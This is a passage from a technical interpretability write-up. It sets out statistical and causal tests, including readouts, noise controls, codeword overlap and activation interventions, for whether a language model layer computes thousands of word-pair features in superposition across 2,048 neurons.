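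Each pair needs texts that end with the full pair, texts with only its first word in place, texts with only its second, and texts with neither. With 400 texts of each kind, the total is 8 million texts, or 192 million tokens at the 24 tokens per text that Gurnee and colleagues used. A model this small can process that many quickly. Half of the texts are for fitting the readouts and half for testing them. If the readouts for individual texts have a standard deviation of about 0.2, an average over 200 test texts has a standard error of about 0.014, which is precise enough for a pass mark of 0.1.

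Text before "social security" is often about benefits, so a readout for that word pair might detect the topic rather than the words. Shi and colleagues describe a similar problem in a chess model. Sparse autoencoders scored 0.52 for reconstructing the board from an early layer, but the score fell to 0.01 when the researchers left out the squares where pieces start the game. To check for this with word pairs, one can put half of the test examples after unrelated text and require the readouts to work there too.

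The next step is to fit the best readout of the layer's normalised input and calculate its non-linear excess, which is 0 for a weighted sum of the two words and 1 for an AND. If the excess is 0.2, the readout must be wrong by at least 0.2 on average in one of the four kinds of text. Some pairs will probably have a higher excess, because attention can pass on more of "social" when the current word is "security". For those pairs, the AND is at least partly computed before the layer, so they are excluded from the count, but this isn't evidence against superposition in the rest.

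Criterion 2 requires repeating the fit on the neurons' outputs, measured after the non-linear function. For each pair, the four average readouts should be close to 1, 0, 0 and 0.

The pairs also need to be tested together, because small error rates add up. If each of 5,000 readouts fires wrongly on 2% of texts, there would be about 100 false positives at every token, and a later layer would have little chance of distinguishing the right phrase from them. The example therefore also requires that when a text ends in one of the pairs, that pair's readout is the highest of all 5,000 95% of the time.

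### Finding the codewords

To find a pair's codeword, researchers can limit its readout to a few neurons and gradually allow more. When Gurnee and colleagues did this, the test error fell steadily and then leveled off. They suggest that the number of neurons at which it leveled off may be the number the model uses for a pair. If the error keeps falling until the readout uses most of the layer, the code may be dense, like the one that small networks learned for pairwise ANDs. Researchers would then have to compare patterns of weights instead of lists of neurons.

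Suppose each codeword turns out to have six neurons, about the same as in the 50-neuron network trained under the fourth-power loss. The 5,000 codewords then have 30,000 places to fill, so each neuron belongs to about 15 of them. If the model assigned neurons at random, we would expect the following for each pair:

- about 87 other pairs have at least one neuron in common with it
- on average, only about half a pair has two or more in common with it

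Much more overlap than this would need an explanation. "Social security" and "social media" might share several neurons because those neurons detect "social", so the comparison should leave out pairs that share a word.

Some neurons may also respond to a broad property, such as "medical" or "legal". Together, 400 such neurons could distinguish 5,000 pairs fairly well, even though each represents only one property. If a description of the property predicts which new pairs activate a neuron, that neuron should not count as shared.

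### Counting functions and neurons

Shi and colleagues propose a measure called the packing degree, the number of features that can be read accurately per dimension. It depends on the list of features, the layer, the type of readout, the permitted error and, in practice, the test data, so researchers have to state all of these. If all 5,000 pairs passed, the packing degree would be at least 2.4. Shi and colleagues found no reported packing degree for any trained network.

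A packing degree above 1 would show that the layer holds more readable features than it has neurons, but not that it computed them, so the count should include only pairs that also pass the other tests. A low count is harder to interpret because the search may have missed some features. To show that the packing degree is at most 1, researchers would have to prove that no permitted readout does better.

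Researchers can also pass the test without finding more than 2,048 functions. They can choose *k* neurons, fix all the others at their average outputs, refit the readouts and count the functions they still recover. If each neuron computed only one function, *k* neurons could provide at most *k* functions. Recovering more than *k* therefore shows sharing among those neurons, whatever the others do.

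Both ways of counting have two traps.

**The dimension limit.** The outputs of *N* neurons span at most *N* dimensions. If 5,000 functions could take any combination of values, weighted sums of 2,048 neurons could not recover them all. More functions than neurons can be separated only when few are active at once. Even then, each active function must leak into the readouts of others. If *m* functions each have a readout of 1 when active alone, the typical leak is at least

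√((*m* − *N*)/(*N*(*m* − 1)))

For 5,000 functions and 2,048 neurons, this minimum is 0.017. But later layers receive the results through a residual stream of only 512 dimensions, which raises the minimum to 0.042. A leak of that size is harmless with one active pair, but with 100 active functions, leaks of random sign would typically add up to about 0.42, nearly enough to make an absent function look present. The test should therefore use inputs with realistic numbers of active functions.

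The limit also means that only independent functions on the list should count. For example, "social security", "national security" and "either of the two" are three entries but only two independent functions, because the third is the sum of the first two.

**Extreme precision.** Only one word pair can end at a token, so two neurons could in principle distinguish all 5,000 pairs. Each pair would have its own point on a circle, where its readout would be highest, but the readout at the neighbouring points would be only 0.0000008 lower. Shi and colleagues make the general point that a layer's width imposes no limit unless precision is also limited.

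Adding noise rules out such codes. In the example, researchers would add random noise to every neuron, with a standard deviation of 20% of the neuron's usual activation when it fires. The average of a six-neuron codeword would then vary by only about 0.08, so most pairs should still be readable. The two-neuron circle could distinguish only about eight pairs, with an error rate of about 5%. If a neuron's activation varies by more than 20% between texts that end in the same pair, the added noise should be at least as large as that variation.

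### Predicting the false signals

If the codewords for "social security" and "blood pressure" share one of their six neurons, "blood pressure" should raise the readout for "social security" to about 0.17. If they share two, the readout should rise to 0.33. Researchers can predict these false signals for the 87 or so pairs whose codewords overlap with a given pair's, then compare the readouts for those pairs with those for an equal number that don't overlap.

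This test is circular if the prediction starts from measured neuron outputs. A readout is a weighted sum of those outputs, so anyone who has measured them for "blood pressure" can calculate its false signal exactly. The prediction has to start from the weights instead. Researchers can multiply each neuron's input weights by the average input for each word, work out which pairs of words should make the neuron fire, and predict the false signals from that. They can then compare these predictions with the signals measured on new text.

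The prediction should also be more accurate than a simpler one based on how similar the inputs are. "Blood pressure" might raise the readout for "blood sugar" because the two inputs are alike, which could happen even if each had dedicated neurons. A correlation of 0.7 would therefore be convincing only if similarity alone predicted the signals much less accurately.

An explanation is especially valuable if it predicts the model's mistakes, which Sharkey and colleagues list as one way to validate it. Suppose an unrelated phrase activates four of the six neurons for "social security". The readout for "social security" would be about 0.67, and the model might wrongly predict "number" as the next word. Such phrases would be hard to find among the 5,000 pairs. If codewords are random, only three or four of the 12.5 million ways to choose two pairs would give codewords that share even three neurons.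 But ordinary text contains far more phrases to search.

### What interventions can show

Criteria 6 and 7 are about causes, and causal abstraction is the most developed theory of what they require. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it, researchers write their explanation as a small causal model and assign parts of the network to its variables. Here the small model would have variables for the first word, the second word and the phrase. The explanation is correct if changing part of the network has the same effect as changing the matching variable in the small model.

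There are two common ways to test this, and the 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) discusses both:

- *Interchange interventions* copy activations from one input to another and check for a predicted change. For instance, copying the six neurons' activations from "airport security" into a text about "social security" should make the model act as if the phrase were absent. The share of cases with the predicted result is a graded measure of how well the explanation fits.
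- *Causal scrubbing* replaces activations that should make no difference and checks that behaviour stays the same. If only six neurons detect "social security", replacing the other 2,042 with their values from other suitable texts should not stop the model from recognising it.

Circuit studies also use three more specific standards. A circuit should reproduce the model's behaviour (faithfulness), leave out nothing important (completeness) and contain nothing unnecessary (minimality). Real circuits rarely meet all three. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, they typically explain 60–80% of the variation in behaviour, and it would be unrealistic to expect much more from six neurons.

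Good scores still don't guarantee that an explanation is the right one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that current criteria can't guarantee a unique explanation of a network, and recommends causal abstraction partly because such an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states. Lin and Liu (2026) summarize the problem in *Position* as "Validation is not identification". They describe an experiment in which changing activations along the supposedly correct direction had the expected effect, but so did changing them along a perpendicular direction. None of the ten papers they audited had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, but they chose the papers deliberately, so the audit doesn't show how common this omission is.

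Lin and Liu name three assumptions behind interventions that copy activations: the chosen components include every causal route, the intervention doesn't switch on routes that are normally idle, and the measurement captures the behaviour in question. They want researchers to state such assumptions, test at least one and explain how the conclusion would change if it were false. The risk of switching on idle routes is particularly relevant to superposition, because many of the circuits that share a layer's neurons are idle at any moment.

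### Changing one codeword

In the example, researchers would choose 400 of the 5,000 pairs at random and replace each codeword's activations with those from a text that contains the pair's second word but not its first. They would compare the resulting change in the model's next-word predictions with the change from replacing the activations of all 2,048 neurons in the layer. A pair would pass if replacing its codeword's activations produced at least 60% of the whole-layer change and replacing those of six other neurons with similar activity produced less than 20%.

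Researchers can replace a neuron's value with zero, its average or its value on another text, and Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that measures of faithfulness depend on such choices. A result that holds for only one method is therefore weak. Sharkey and colleagues also cite evidence that a circuit can match a model well on average but poorly on individual inputs, so each pair needs its own score.

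These results would show that the codeword matters, but not that its neurons are shared. To test sharing, the researchers can make the same replacement where other phrases end. Removing the neurons for "social security" should weaken detection by about a third for pairs that share two of these neurons, by about a sixth for pairs that share one, and not at all for the rest. Later layers may hide a loss as small as a sixth, but averaging over the roughly 87 overlapping pairs, with 200 texts each, could reveal even a slight effect on the model's predictions. This is the most direct test of sharing, because if the neurons were dedicated to "social security", removing them would not affect these unrelated phrases.

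Researchers could also apply the transplant test from the 50-neuron network, moving the activity from the codeword for "social security" to the one for "credit card" and checking whether the model's predictions shift towards words that usually follow "credit card". The shift may be incomplete, because the residual stream still contains the original words. Keeping each neuron's activity within its normal range reduces the risk of activating a pathway that is normally inactive.

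### Showing that later layers use the result

A layer's output affects the model's prediction through later layers, which take it as input, and also directly, because the residual stream carries it to the final scores for the next word. To isolate the effect through later layers, researchers can change only what layers 2 to 5 receive and keep the direct contribution at its original value. If the prediction still changes, those layers use the output.

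These compute-intensive tests can be run on a sample of 400 of the 5,000 pairs. For the passing pairs to outnumber the 2,048 neurons, more than 41% of all pairs must pass. If at least 184 of the 400 pass (46%), the 95% confidence interval is entirely above 41%. A pair counts only if it has also passed the earlier tests.

The sample size has to stay at 400. If researchers kept adding pairs and stopped as soon as the result looked good, an ordinary confidence interval would be too optimistic. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) evaluates causal claims with methods that remain valid no matter when researchers stop.

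A pair may also fail because the model has a backup for it. Sharkey and colleagues list backup behaviour among the known weaknesses of circuit-finding methods. The standard of 184 is therefore demanding, and missing it would not rule out computation in superposition.

### Controls that should fail

Rearranging the words on the list gives 5,000 nonsense pairs, such as "prime security". Detecting these should not help a model predict text. They might still pass the accuracy test, which allows an error of 0.1, because a layer of 2,048 random neurons can make any AND readable with a typical error of about 0.07 when inputs are sparse enough. Real pairs might pass in a layer with shuffled weights for the same reason. But neither kind of pair should have codewords of only six neurons, and both should fail the tests of later use. If nonsense pairs passed as often as real ones, the layer would be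 mixing its inputs in a general way rather than detecting learned phrases.

The whole procedure also needs a trial on networks whose mechanisms are known. The 50-neuron network should pass the tests that apply to a single layer, and a network that computes with dedicated neurons but stores the results in overlapping directions should fail them. The tests are too strict if the 50-neuron network fails and too lenient if the other network passes. A stronger trial would use the dense layer that Korznikov and colleagues trained to imitate a wider sparse one, since it processes real text and the neurons it imitates are known.

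The 50-neuron network also shows why researchers should report how errors are spread across functions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim divided the standard deviation of the errors for the 100 features by the average error. The result was close to 1 for the network that learned half of the features and ignored the rest, but below 0.05 for the networks that shared neurons. The average error alone could hide this difference. In the word-pair example, a layer with dedicated neurons might detect 2,048 pairs perfectly and miss the other 2,952.

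They also compared their network with a stronger version of the dedicated solution, which adds a constant to the outputs it ignores. The constant lowered the dedicated solution's loss only slightly, from 28 to 26 times that of the trained network. A random network's loss was 56 times that of the trained network. Tests on a language model should also include a comparison with the best explanation that involves no sharing, not just with a random layer.

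### An ambiguous outcome

Suppose 4,100 of the 5,000 pairs pass the accuracy test and their codewords overlap about as much as expected, but only 130 of the 400 sampled pairs pass every test. The estimate is then 1,625 pairs, with a 95% interval from about 1,400 to 1,860. That is fewer than the 2,048 neurons, so the count alone doesn't rule out a dedicated neuron for each pair the model uses.

The result would have several possible explanations. The model might make thousands of pairs readable but use only a third of them. It might use most of them but have backups that hide the effect of the interventions. Or the layer might compute many functions that aren't on the list, such as detecting parts of words or sequences of three tokens.

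The test with *k* neurons could help show whether each pair has a dedicated neuron or shares several with other pairs. Researchers would first run the interventions on all 5,000 pairs to find which ones the model uses. They would then keep a random half of the neurons (1,024) and count how many of the roughly 1,625 pairs they could still read. If each pair had one dedicated neuron, about 812 pairs would remain readable. If each pair had six shared neurons and any two were enough to read it, about 1,450 would remain readable, because 89% of pairs would keep at least two of their neurons.

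If clearly more than 1,024 functions passed the noise test, that would show that the layer computes in superposition, even though the full list had fallen short. If only about 900 passed, some pairs might have dedicated neurons and others shared ones, or the shared codewords might need more than two neurons to work. Researchers could then repeat the test with different values of *k*, or add more kinds of functions to the list. Until one of these counts exceeded the number of neurons, they could say only that the layer shares neurons between functions the model uses, not that it computes more functions than it has neurons.
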